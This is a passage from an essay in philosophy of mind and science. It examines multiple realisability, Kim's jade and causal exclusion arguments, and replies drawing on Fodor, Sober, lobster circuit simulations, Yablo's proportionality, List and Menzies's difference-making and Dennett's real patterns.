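| Physical law *n* | *P*<sub>n</sub> | *Q*<sub>n</sub> |

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>n</sub> are the realisers of *S*, and *Q*<sub>1</sub> to *Q*<sub>n</sub> are realisers of *T*. From the physical laws we can infer that

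*P*<sub>1</sub> or *P*<sub>2</sub> or … or *P*<sub>n</sub> brings about *Q*<sub>1</sub> or *Q*<sub>2</sub> or … or *Q*<sub>n</sub>.

Fodor accepted that this statement is true whenever the higher-level law has no exceptions, but he denied that it is itself a law. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but he did not think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. If he is right, physics has no law that could replace the higher-level one.

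The schema also explains how a higher-level law can have exceptions when physics has none. Suppose *S* has one more realiser, whose physical effects include no realiser of *T*. Ann's decision to pick up her umbrella might occur in a brain that is about to have a seizure. The decision then fails to produce the usual action, and a physiologist can explain why without finding any exception to the laws of physics. We could make psychology's laws stricter by recognising a new kind of decision for each physical realiser, but we would lose the generalisation about decisions.

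Fodor denied that we do psychology only because neurons are small and hidden inside the skull. He argued that even if every pain is a brain event, pain need not be a kind of brain event. On his view, someone who could watch every neuron, as Nozick's Martians could, would still need psychology's groupings to state its generalisations.

### Two minerals called jade

Kim accepted that mental states have many realisers and argued that this is a problem for psychology. He compared them to jade, which people once took to be a single mineral but which is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. "Jade is green" therefore combines two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green.

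Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all to be green, but then learn from the records that every piece was jadeite. We have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite, so we can't be confident that the next piece of jade will be green. In Kim's view, "jade is green" is not projectible, although "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green" are.

Kim supported this by showing what would happen if we could project over any list we liked. Suppose many observations confirm that emeralds are green. Every green emerald is also an instance of the claim that everything that is an emerald or a tomato is green. If our emeralds confirmed that claim, they would also confirm its consequence that tomatoes are green. (I have supplied the tomato example, but the argument is Kim's.) Joining things with "or" is a problem only when they are too different. We can safely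 project over "African emeralds or other emeralds", because African emeralds are similar to the rest.

Pain seems to be in a worse position than jade, since philosophers imagine it in humans, reptiles and Martians. Kim considers the generalisation that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is true of humans, it is because of how human brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so he sees no reason to expect the same of them.

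Kim turned this into a general argument:

1. Things belong to the same scientific kind only in so far as they have similar causal powers.
2. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its physical realiser.
3. Pain's realisers in different species have different causal powers.
4. Therefore pain is not a single scientific kind.

He supported the second premise by arguing that anyone who denies it must accept powers that appear "magically" at the higher level. Those who defend pain as a kind can still reject the third premise and say that the realisers share their causal powers. But then the realisers have something physical in common to which pain can reduce, so psychology is not independent of physics. If the realisers do not share their causal powers, psychology has no single subject.

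Kim's view still allows that people are in pain. He noted that there are certainly tables, even though there are no laws about tables as such. He wrote that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science", and expected it to divide into a science of human minds, a science of reptile minds and so on, each of which reduces to the biology of its species.

The division could go further than species. Kim considered the objection that people's brains may differ so much that even "human pain" has many realisers. He replied that neuroscientists would hardly search for the neural basis of mental states if they expected huge differences between people. If such differences did exist, he added, each person's psychology would reduce separately to that person's neurobiology. This is a serious drawback, because we constantly use what we know about some people to predict others.

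### Why is there anything except physics?

Fodor replied in a 1997 paper subtitled *Still Autonomous After All These Years*. He agreed with Kim about jade but denied that pain is like jade. To be jade is to be either jadeite or nephrite, so the list of jade's realisers is complete. If pain is defined by what it does, the list of its realisers is open, because a creature with a chemistry we have never imagined might also feel it.

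He also accused Kim of assuming what he needed to prove. We would have to study Martians to find out whether a generalisation about human pain holds for them. Fodor thought that, in the sciences we have, very different small-scale processes often produce the same large-scale regularity. He imagined Kim asking, "So then, why is there anything except physics?", and admitted that he had no idea how to answer. Loewer (2009) took up the question in *Why is there anything except physics?*. He found it implausible that the special sciences have laws over and above those of physics, and thought that Fodor's view is better understood as a claim about how we come to know and explain things.

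Fodor's distinction between open and closed lists does not fully answer Kim. An open list gives us more reason to worry about the next case, because the next realiser might be unlike all the earlier ones. Fodor's point about evidence is stronger. The imaginary jade records are weak evidence about jade in general because every sample was jadeite. If half had been nephrite, we would have had good evidence about both minerals. If we also knew that jewellers chose their stones by colour, we would have had some reason to think a third mineral with the same uses might be green.

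*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) also discusses an argument about the strength of hypotheses. We can hypothesise that certain physical states all cause *T*, or that they all realise *S* and *S* causes *T*. The second hypothesis is stronger, and Fodor held that scientists should prefer the strongest hypothesis that fits the evidence, other things being equal. Sober objected that the two hypotheses do not compete, and that we can strengthen any hypothesis by adding an irrelevant claim. But the claim about *S* is relevant if our list of physical states is incomplete. The second hypothesis predicts that a newly discovered realiser of *S* will cause *T*, which we can test, whereas the first predicts nothing in particular about it.

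### Is the unified explanation better?

Sober rejected Fodor's claim that physics cannot explain higher-level laws. If we have all the physical laws in Fodor's schema and a complete list of what realises *S* and *T*, we can derive "*S* brings about *T*" by logic. Fodor would say that the derivation does not explain the law, because it relies on statements full of "or" that are not laws. Sober saw no reason to rule out such statements. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C already covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. Sober agreed that this case differs in that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, but he did not think the difference prevents a law from covering several processes.

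The derivation is less unified than the higher-level law, since it explains similar effects by different causes. Sober denied that this makes it a worse explanation. He distinguished deciding what to believe from choosing an explanation among the things we already believe. When two theories fit the data about equally well, the more unified one will often predict better, so unity is a reason to believe it. But once we accept both the general explanation and the detailed one, we no longer have to decide which to believe. The general one covers more cases and the detailed one tells us more about each case, and Sober thought that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

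He used smoking to illustrate the value of detail. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two ingredients that cause lung cancer, but never both. A doctor can attribute a patient's cancer to smoking or to inhaling the first ingredient. The second explanation applies to fewer patients, but it could be more useful if the two ingredients tended to produce different tumours that needed different treatments.

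The example also provides a way to judge a higher-level kind. Sober showed that the risk from smoking is an average of the risks from the two ingredients, weighted by how common each is. Suppose the first ingredient gives 20% of smokers cancer and the second gives it to 10%. If half of all smokers inhale each, the overall risk is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.

If manufacturers change their tobacco so that 90% of smokers inhale the first ingredient, the risk rises to 19%. A prediction based on "smokers have a 15% risk" will then fail, for the reason Kim's jade example would lead us to expect. But if both ingredients carried a 15% risk, the prediction would still hold, however much the ingredients differed in other ways.

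Kim's argument would also affect much more than psychology. Sober points out that biologists have many well-confirmed models of how altruism evolves, and that these models are about fitness, an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. The physical properties that make a bacterium fit have little in common with those that make a zebra fit. If having many realisers disqualified a scientific kind, these models could not work as well as they do.

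### What the realisers share

On the real-pattern view, different pains share a role in a regularity that still holds when the realiser changes, just as the stockbroker's possible phone calls shared an effect on the market. We can test for such a regularity as we would for any other pattern. Suppose we have records of how ten species respond to injury. If one set of generalisations about pain fits all ten, we only have to state it once. If each species needs its own set, using the word "pain" for all ten doesn't shorten the description. The test could support Fodor's view for one generalisation and Kim's for another.

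Kim could accept most of this. Ned Block had asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common if each reduces to a different brain state. Kim answered that they share a pattern of connections to inputs, outputs and other internal states. He added that this pattern is not intrinsic to the pains, and that functionalists, who define mental states by such connections, should not expect anything more. Dennett did not want anything more either. The remaining disagreement is whether we can project from one realiser to another.

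Sober raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks the pattern settles this. People often say that higher-level sciences "capture patterns" that physicists would miss. He allows that "pineapple or prime number" is a joke answer to what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, and that a list of realisers may be no better. But describing a pattern is different from explaining it. If we ask why Martians in pain should behave like humans in pain, the answer that pain is a pattern found in both only repeats what we wanted explained.

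### Why gases obey the same law

Sometimes we can explain why a regularity holds despite differences in the underlying details. Ladyman distinguishes two ways in which the behaviour of gases is independent of molecular details. First, the molecules in a bottle of helium can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, or microstates, that give the same pressure, volume and temperature. Second, hydrogen, helium and air all obey the same gas laws, at least approximately, although they consist of different molecules.

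A simple calculation explains the second fact. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces back and forth at speed *v* between two walls that are a distance *L* apart. It gives a wall a push of 2*mv* each time it hits, and it returns to the same wall every 2*L*/*v* seconds. The average force on the wall is therefore

2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*<sup>2</sup>/*L*.

At a given temperature, *mv*<sup>2</sup> has the same average in every gas. A helium atom is about twice as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, so it typically moves about 30% more slowly. It hits the wall harder but less often, and these differences cancel. Equal numbers of molecules in equal volumes at the same temperature therefore exert the same pressure.

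The answer to Kim in this case is that the realisers share a causal power, so the gas laws reduce to molecular mechanics. Fodor could not use them as examples of irreducible laws. But nobody concludes that pressure is unreal, and Kim himself says that a property survives if it reduces in this uniform way. A realist about patterns can therefore accept this side of his dilemma.

Gases also show where the third step of Kim's argument goes wrong. Hydrogen burns and helium doesn't, so their causal powers differ, but it doesn't follow that they differ in the powers that matter for pressure. Fodor made this point in 1974, writing that events of different physical types must still share some properties, and that neuroscientists might be able to explain why different brain events have the same effect on behaviour. Kim's warning about jade still applies to each generalisation separately. Someone who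 has tested only helium can predict the pressure of hydrogen, but should not conclude that a hydrogen balloon is safe near a flame.

The explanation is different for money. Anyone who can pay a debt with either of two coins gains by handing over the one worth less as metal. This reason applies to any sort of money, provided people can tell the good from the bad and creditors must accept both. Shells, coins and cheques share a role in what people do rather than a quantity like *mv*<sup>2</sup>, and the law holds for all of them because people have the same reason to act in each case.

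Explaining the regularities of belief in this way would be circular, since the explanation already mentions people's reasons. But we can explain them by natural selection and learning. An animal that keeps looking for food where it has learned there is none will probably starve, whatever its brain is made of. Selection depends on what a brain gets the animal to do, so different mechanisms that do the same job can survive equally well. This gives us reason to expect some similarities between humans and octopuses, which both have to find food and avoid danger, but much less reason to expect them to become anxious in the same circumstances.

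The real-pattern view therefore does not answer Kim by itself. It lets us test whether a regularity survives a change of realiser, but we have to explain case by case why it survives. We have quite a good idea why this happens with gases and some idea why it happens with minds, whereas Fodor thought he had no idea why there is anything except physics. The explanations for gases and minds have little in common.

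### Does multiple realisation actually occur?

Both sides have so far assumed that minds have many kinds of realiser. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, challenge this assumption by looking at how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Researchers identify brain areas largely by their function, using psychological tests, and compare the areas across species. This method should not work if human and monkey brains had nothing in common when they did the same job.

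Bechtel and Mundale suspect that philosophers have used different standards for minds and brains. When we call both a person and an octopus "hungry", we ignore large differences in how they look for food and what they will eat. If we then say their brains are in different states, we are using a more detailed standard for brains than we used for minds. If we described minds and brains in equal detail, the person and the octopus might be alike in both or different in both, depending on how much detail we used.

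This is a good reason to distrust quick examples such as hunger in an octopus, but a weaker reason to think that each mental state has one physical realiser. If we identify brain areas partly by their psychological functions, we should expect areas and functions to match. The cells within an area could still do the same job in several ways. Bechtel and Mundale also limit their conclusion to living things, so it does not rule out a mind made of silicon.

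Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set out stricter criteria in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). For two things to be different realisations of one kind:

1. one science must put them in the same kind;
2. another science must put them in different kinds;
3. the features that lead the second science to separate them must be among those that lead the first to group them together; and
4. the differences must be more than the variation that the first science already recognises within the kind.

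A red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third test, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings can pass, since both remove corks but by different mechanisms.

Hydrogen and helium also seem not to be two realisations, in Polger and Shapiro's strict sense, of a gas that obeys the gas laws. Chemists distinguish them by the number of protons in their atoms, which plays no part in calculating pressure. Yet the laws are just as useful for predicting the behaviour of both. This suggests that the reality of a higher-level pattern does not depend on multiple realisation in the strict sense. The first of Ladyman's two facts about gases is enough, because even if helium were the only gas in the universe, we could still describe it briefly by its pressure, volume and temperature.

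Polger and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion about science in general in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*. They argue that even if mental processes turned out to be abstract computations that anything could carry out, we would still need another account of why there are special sciences, because weather and rocks have their own sciences and are clearly not computations of that sort.

This helps Dennett more than Fodor. Fodor's case against reduction depends on physical differences between the realisers. Dennett needs only a description that leaves out detail and still supports successful predictions, and there could be such a description even if every believer had the same kind of brain.

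### Twenty million lobster circuits

Some of the best evidence about how much neural detail can vary comes from the lobster's stomach. A small group of neurons there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and used five or six versions of each neuron. Trying every combination required 20,250,000 simulations.

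| Circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Three bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the range of real lobsters on 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The researchers took the ranges for the 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between them, from recordings of 99 lobsters. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a rhythm within these ranges if the synapses had suitable strengths. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits.

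Picking out one of the 20,250,000 circuits takes about 24.3 bits, and picking out one of the 452,516 that passed takes about 18.8 bits. Learning that a circuit has the right rhythm therefore provides about 5.5 bits and leaves most of its detail unspecified, but this detail makes little difference for predicting the rhythm.

At least some pairs of these circuits seem to produce the rhythm by different mechanisms, and so to be multiple realisations by Polger and Shapiro's criteria. The strengths of the synapses help to produce the rhythm, whereas the colour of a corkscrew doesn't help to pull a cork. And since six of the synapses could have a strength of zero, some successful circuits lacked a connection that others had. Still, one could say that the circuits contain the same three types of neuron and differ only in degree, like watches with longer and shorter hands, and it is hard to say where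 a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

A simulation shows which circuits could work, but real lobsters might use only a few of them. On these grounds, Nowotny and Rabinovich question in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether real circuits vary as much as the simulated ones. Prinz and colleagues, however, cite measurements of the same identified neuron in different animals, in which the density of certain electrical channels varied severalfold. More recent models also allow wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 adjustable quantities varied over more than 94% of the allowed range in one set of model circuits with closely matched timing.

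Circuits that produce the same rhythm may still respond differently to disturbances. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a network can shift the timing of its bursts and so reveal how strongly its neurons are connected. Kim could fairly say that such circuits have different causal powers. By his argument, we should then divide "the pyloric rhythm" into as many kinds as there are types of circuit, which might mean nearly one kind for each lobster.

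That would be a poor way to do physiology. Prinz and colleagues suggest that a lobster's nervous system may regulate the rhythm itself, both during development and afterwards, more tightly than the properties of individual neurons and synapses, because behaving appropriately presumably matters far more to the animal than having any particular synaptic strength. If so, we can explain why the rhythm survives changes in the circuit, and why we should expect it to break down under conditions that lobsters seldom meet. Someone who had recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters could predict it fairly well in the hundredth without knowing the strength of a single synapse.

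## If the physical facts fix everything, what can beliefs cause?

Even if a physiologist can ignore the strengths of a lobster's synapses, those synapses still produce the rhythm. Similarly, we use Ann's belief about the rain to predict that she will take an umbrella, but on any given morning particular neurons make her arm move. If those neurons are enough to move it, the belief seems to have nothing left to cause.

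### What supervenience leaves open

Kim used a definition of supervenience that spells out how the physical level fixes the mental one. Baltimore (2013), in *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion*, sets it out. Necessarily, if anything has a mental property *M* at some time, it has a physical property *P* at that time such that, necessarily, anything with *P* has *M*. In symbols, leaving out the times:

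□ ∀*M* ∀*x* (*Mx* → ∃*P* (*Px* ∧ □ ∀*y* (*Py* → *My*)))

The box means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". If *M* is Ann's belief that it will rain, *P* could be a complete physical description of her and her surroundings. The reverse need not hold, as with the two alarm clocks. Bob may share the belief but have a different *P*.

The formula does not mention causes, and a property that supervenes on the physical facts may have many effects or none. Suppose Ann's brain contains an even number of atoms. This property supervenes on the physical facts, since the number can't become odd without a physical change, but it makes no difference to whether she takes an umbrella. Her brain's temperature also supervenes on the physical facts, and a high enough fever would make a great deal of difference to what she does.

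Supervenience is not a causal relation. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) argues that we should not postulate a causal relation between a higher-level state and the physical state on which it supervenes, because the higher-level state can't change unless the physical one does. So we should ask whether Ann's belief causes something later, such as the movement of her arm, rather than whether it causes the neural state that realises it.

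In Kim's formula, the physical facts determine whether Ann has the belief. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, describes a looser relation called stochastic supervenience, in which the physical facts determine only how probable each higher-level state is. Kim's version is the special case in which one state has a probability of 1. The looser relation also does not settle what the higher-level state can cause.

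### Kim's exclusion argument

According to Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, philosophers usually credit the exclusion argument to Norman Malcolm, who used it in 1968 to argue that reasons could not be causes of action. Kim refined it and drew a different conclusion. Applied to Ann, it has five premises:

1. Ann's belief is distinct from the physical state that realises it.
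2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring it about.
3. Ann's belief causes a physical effect, the movement of her arm.
4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing else causes it at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination.
5. The effects of beliefs are not regularly cases of overdetermination.

If two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, the death is overdetermined. The second premise implies that Ann's arm movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the state of her neurons. The first implies that this state is not her belief. It then follows from the fourth and fifth premises that her belief does not cause the movement, which contradicts the third.

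At least one premise must be false. Malcolm denied that reasons cause physical effects. Kim gave up the first premise and concluded that mental properties are physical properties. This is one reason he was willing to divide pain into a separate kind for each species, as he divided jade into two minerals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives a common argument for the second premise. Physicists have explained a vast number of physical events and have never needed anything mental to fill a gap. This leaves room for an additional, non-physical cause, such as a soul that pushes Ann's arm at exactly the moment her neurons do. The fifth premise rules that out, because it would be an intolerable coincidence if two independent processes met every time anyone acted.

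Kim extended the argument to thoughts that lead to other thoughts. Suppose Ann's belief that it will rain leads her to believe that the picnic is off. The second belief has its own realiser, and once that realiser occurs, Ann must have the second belief. So it seems her first belief could cause the second only by causing that realiser, but the earlier state of her neurons has already caused it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning threatens the causal role of any property with many physical realisers, not just mental ones, including the properties that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Others answer that we still have to explain how any of these properties can be causes.

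### Do a belief and its realiser compete?

The firing squad is a poor model for Ann's case. We can ask whether the victim would have died if only one soldier had fired, because each could have fired without the other. But Ann's neural state could not have occurred in the same surroundings without the belief it realises. So the two aren't independent, and it is no coincidence that they occur together.

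In the encyclopedia's better comparison, Gus steps on Lilian's toe, and both he and his foot hurt her. We don't conclude that the two causes coincided by chance, or that the foot's causal role rules out Gus's. Some philosophers hold that mental properties are related to their realisers in a similar way, because the causal powers of a mental property are among those of its realiser. Karen Bennett (2024), in *Emergence Exclusion and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, discusses Wilson's version of this reply and asks what solving the problem would require.

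*Experiments on Causal Exclusion* calls philosophers who accept both causes in this way "conciliationists". They can accept everything Kim says about the physical facts and reject his fourth or fifth premise, depending on whether they count such cases as overdetermination. But if Ann's neurons have all the powers of her belief and more, Kim can still ask why we should mention the belief. Conciliationists need to say what we learn from citing it.

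Another reply gives the two causes different effects. There are many ways to hail a cab, and one could say that a particular neural state explains why an arm rose along a particular path, while a belief explains why the movement was a case of hailing a cab at all. This only partly avoids the problem, because once the arm has risen in that way in that street, the person has hailed a cab, so the neural state seems to have caused that too.

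### The pigeon and the scarlet patch

Raatikainen traces the trouble to the phrase "sufficient cause", which he thinks confuses sufficiency with causation. A condition can be sufficient for something without causing it. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth-control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. Taking the pills is sufficient for that result, in the sense that no man who takes them gets pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without them either.

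A cause can also fall far short of being sufficient. Raatikainen cites a risk of 5.5% of eventually developing cancer for each sievert of radiation. If 10,000 people each receive a hundredth of a sievert, we should expect

10,000 × 0.01 × 5.5% = 5.5

extra cancers. The radiation causes those few cancers, although almost everyone who receives the same dose escapes. What the pills lack and the radiation has is that it makes a difference to what happens.

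In 1992 Stephen Yablo used a pigeon called Sophie to argue that a cause must also be proportional to its effect, including neither too little nor too much. Sophie's trainers have taught her to peck only at red targets. They show her a scarlet target, and she pecks. We can compare three candidate causes by asking what she would do if each were present or absent.

| Candidate cause | If it were present, would she peck? | If it were absent, would she refrain? |
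|---|---|---|
| The target has some colour | Not always, because she ignores blue | Yes |
| The target is red | Yes | Yes |
| The target is scarlet | Yes | No, because she would peck at crimson |

Only redness has a "yes" in both columns. Yet being scarlet is sufficient for the pecking, and redness supervenes on the exact shade, so Kim's principle implies that the scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck and the redness did not. Yablo thought the reverse. Ann's belief that it will rain is like redness, and the exact state of her neurons is like scarlet.

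Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, doubts that we should go as far as Yablo. He agrees with an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose one quantity depends on another, and an input of either 3 or 22 gives an output of 6. If the input is 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused the output to be 6 merely because 22 would have given the same result.

Woodward therefore distinguishes between saying something false and leaving something out. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured falsely implies that she would peck at blue, while the claim that she pecked because it was scarlet leaves out that she would peck at other reds. Woodward thinks this omission makes the claim worse but not false, and that proportionality comes in degrees.

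This answers the question for the conciliationist. A description of Ann's neurons on Tuesday may correctly identify a cause of what she did, but it leaves out that she would have taken the umbrella in many other neural states. Mentioning her belief supplies that information. For the same reason, Woodward's view gives no grounds for denying that her neurons were a cause.

### List and Menzies's result

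List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, went further and worked out exactly when a higher-level cause shuts out a lower-level one. In their account, *F* makes a difference to *G* if and only if:

1. *G* is present in all the nearest situations in which *F* is present; and
2. *G* is absent in all the nearest situations in which *F* is absent.

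The "nearest" situations are the possible situations most like the actual one in relevant respects. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and only the two largest cure an illness. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because 100 would not have cured her. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because she would also have recovered on 200. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions, so taking at least that much made the difference to her recovery.

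List and Menzies borrow this treatment of possible situations from David Lewis, with one change. Lewis thought that no other situation could be as near to the actual one as it is to itself, which would make the first condition hold automatically whenever *F* and *G* both actually occur. List and Menzies count situations that differ from the actual one only in unimportant details as equally near, so the condition can fail even then.

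Their main example comes from experiments by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which Woodward had already discussed. The researchers recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach for things, and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They based their predictions on the neurons' average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can give the same average. So a monkey could have the same intention with many different patterns of firing.

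Let *M* be the intention, *N* the exact pattern of firing that realises it on this occasion, and *B* the reaching. For *N* to make a difference, the monkey would have to fail to reach in all the nearest situations without *N*. But in some of those situations another pattern realises the same intention, and the monkey reaches anyway. So *N* does not make the difference, although *M* can. List and Menzies prove the general result:

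Suppose *M* makes a difference to *B*. Then its realiser *N* makes no difference to *B* if and only if *B* still occurs in some of the nearest situations in which *M* is present without *N*.

They call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Kim's principle then holds, but the intention remains as the cause. They also show that exclusion can run upwards or not occur. We can produce all three results with a pigeon, Sophie, and a box of targets. In each row of the table, the trainer has just taken a scarlet target from the box and Sophie has pecked at it. Suppose the nearest alternatives are the other targets the trainer could have taken.

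| Sophie pecks at | Other targets in the box | Does being red make a difference? | Does being scarlet make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any red target | crimson, green | Yes | No |
| only scarlet targets | crimson, green | No | Yes |
| any red target | green | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows how a belief could fail to make a difference if the details of the realiser mattered. If only one exact pattern of firing would have led Ann to take her umbrella, and small changes to it would have stopped her, the pattern, not the belief, would make the difference. Whether behaviour depends on the exact pattern in this way is an empirical question. The lobster simulations suggest that nervous systems can tolerate a great deal of variation, but we would need to check each kind of behaviour.

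The third row is more troubling. Sophie's training and the target in front of her are the same as in the first row. Only the contents of the box have changed, yet the scarlet colour now counts as a cause too. It seems odd that what made her peck should depend on targets she never saw.

One way to remove the oddity is to treat causal claims as comparisons, as List and Menzies do. Sophie pecked because what she saw was scarlet rather than green, but not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. Both claims are true whatever is in the box, and its contents only affect which comparison comes to mind. Our interests then determine which comparison we make, but not whether the resulting claim is true.

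List and Menzies suggest that scientists who study higher-level causes usually require them to produce their effects however they are realised. If so, downwards exclusion will be common. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks they put too much weight on whether a cause is sensitive to its realiser. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, draws on some of Yablo's earlier work to develop an alternative account, which casts doubt on List and Menzies's claim that the exclusion principle is false for difference-making.

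Their result also leaves open that a neural property causes the monkey's reaching. The exact sequence of firing does not make the difference, but the average firing rate may. Kim could accept this and identify the monkey's intention with that rate, and the intention would then cause the reaching. A defender of beliefs would need to object only if creatures without such firing rates could have the same intention.

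### The "Free Lunch" sign

Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett was saying that beliefs cause nothing. He replied in a note that they had too simple an idea of causation. Anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he had described has "ipso facto discovered a causal power". A causal power, in his sense, is a difference in the world that makes a later difference, and scientists can test for it by varying one thing and observing another.

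Dennett's example is a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in the window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by there will come to believe they can get a free lunch. Changes in the sign's colour or lettering will affect the crowd less than changes in what passers-by take it to mean. He concluded that the intentional level is obviously the right level for predicting and explaining the sign's power.

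If the owner of the Tokyo restaurant put up a Japanese translation, almost every mark on the sign would be different, but we would expect a crowd like the one in New York. If the New York owner added one letter to change "Free Lunch" to "Free Launch", many hungry people would walk past. The size of the crowd follows the sign's meaning much more closely than its shape.

Dennett's "ipso facto" needs care, because many predictive patterns are not causal. Raatikainen gives the familiar example of a barometer. A sudden drop in the reading regularly comes before a storm but does not cause it, since a fall in air pressure causes both. A long record of readings and storms would pass Dennett's compression test, because we could use the readings to shorten the record of storms. Yet pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather.

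The sign differs from the barometer because we can change its meaning and watch the crowd change. So Dennett's conclusion about causal powers rests on the second half of his definition, which is about varying things. A real pattern in some data helps us see where to look for a cause, but we need an experiment, or a substitute for one, to check whether we have found it.

### Changing one thing to change another

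James Woodward has developed this idea into a theory of causation called interventionism. Roughly, *C* causes *E* if and only if an intervention on *C* would change *E*. An intervention, like a step in an ideal experiment, changes *C* without affecting *E* by any other route. Pushing the barometer needle by hand is an example. An intervention need not be possible in practice, but it must be clear what carrying it out would mean.

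Interventionism fits the "Free Lunch" sign well, but supervenience creates a problem. If we change what passers-by believe, we also change their brains, and those changes might bring them into the restaurant independently of the beliefs. We can't rule this out by holding their brains fixed while we change their beliefs. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) concludes that we shouldn't use interventionism to test whether a higher-level state affects the physical level until somebody explains how to intervene on the higher level without directly changing the lower one. It notes that Woodward relaxed his conditions in 2015 to allow for causes that supervene on lower-level states, but objects to relaxing them for that purpose alone.

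There is a better reason to relax them. When we heat the air in a sealed bottle, its pressure rises, and we count this as evidence that temperature affects pressure, even though nobody could raise the temperature while leaving every molecule moving as before. Kim could reply that the temperature of a gas simply is a matter of how fast its molecules move. But experimenters used this test long before they knew what temperature was, so the test did not depend on that knowledge. It seems reasonable to require an experimenter to hold fixed the other things that could vary independently of what is being tested, but not its realisers.

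*Causal Stance* (2026) tries to meet the stricter demand with the Dual-Laws Model, in which a system controls itself using equations built from higher-level functions of its physical state. The higher-level causes are changes in which functions the system uses and in what order. According to *Causal Stance*, we could make such a change without altering the physical dynamics or the supervenience relations.

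This clarifies what an intervention on a higher level might look like, but it probably won't satisfy Kim. If the choice of functions has a physical realiser, as the settings of a thermostat do, he can repeat his argument about that realiser. If it has none, some physical changes lack a sufficient physical cause, and we have given up his second premise.

### Does making a difference produce anything?

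In later work, Kim agreed with Barry Loewer that the exclusion argument relies on a conception of causation as production. On this conception, a cause generates its effect through a continuous process, such as a flow of energy or a transfer of momentum. Kim thought that human agency requires causation of this kind. In his view, if Ann's belief made a difference to what her arm did but did nothing to move it, she would not have acted on her belief.

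Zhang recounts an example Kim used to separate dependence from production. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. If he had not died then, she would not have become a widow then. But no process ran from his deathbed to her and made her a widow. Her widowhood followed at once from his death and their marriage.

The example shows that not every kind of dependence is causation. It does less to show that beliefs resemble Socrates's death. The umbrella leaves the hall some time after Ann forms her belief, and its leaving does not follow from what "belief" means, since she might have decided to get wet. Similarly, a "Free Lunch" sign may convince people who have just eaten that lunch is free without bringing them in.

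This also helps with a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for functionalists. If a mental state is defined as whatever causes a certain movement, it is trivial to say that it causes the movement. No single belief has such a definition, because what a person does also depends on her other beliefs and desires. But if the definition of the whole set of beliefs and desires guarantees the behaviour, it is trivial to say that the set causes the behaviour.

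Critics of functionalism don't have to adopt Kim's view of causation. *Strengthening the exclusion argument* develops a version of his argument that targets only functionalists. This version doesn't use his exclusion principle and can be adapted to several accounts of causation as dependence. Karen Bennett, whom Raatikainen quotes, also denies that the problem disappears once we reject the view that causation is production. We still need an argument like List and Menzies's to show which premise fails.

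There are also good reasons to doubt that production is the kind of causation that matters here. List and Menzies complain that Kim never explains production clearly. The most developed account, by Phil Dowe, describes causal processes in terms of conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge. Raatikainen repeats Christopher Hitchcock's objection to this account, in which a cue hits a billiard ball and passes on both momentum and a spot of blue chalk. Only the momentum affects where the ball goes, and we would naturally show this by pointing out that the ball would have rolled the same way without the chalk. We would then be using difference-making to decide which transfers count.

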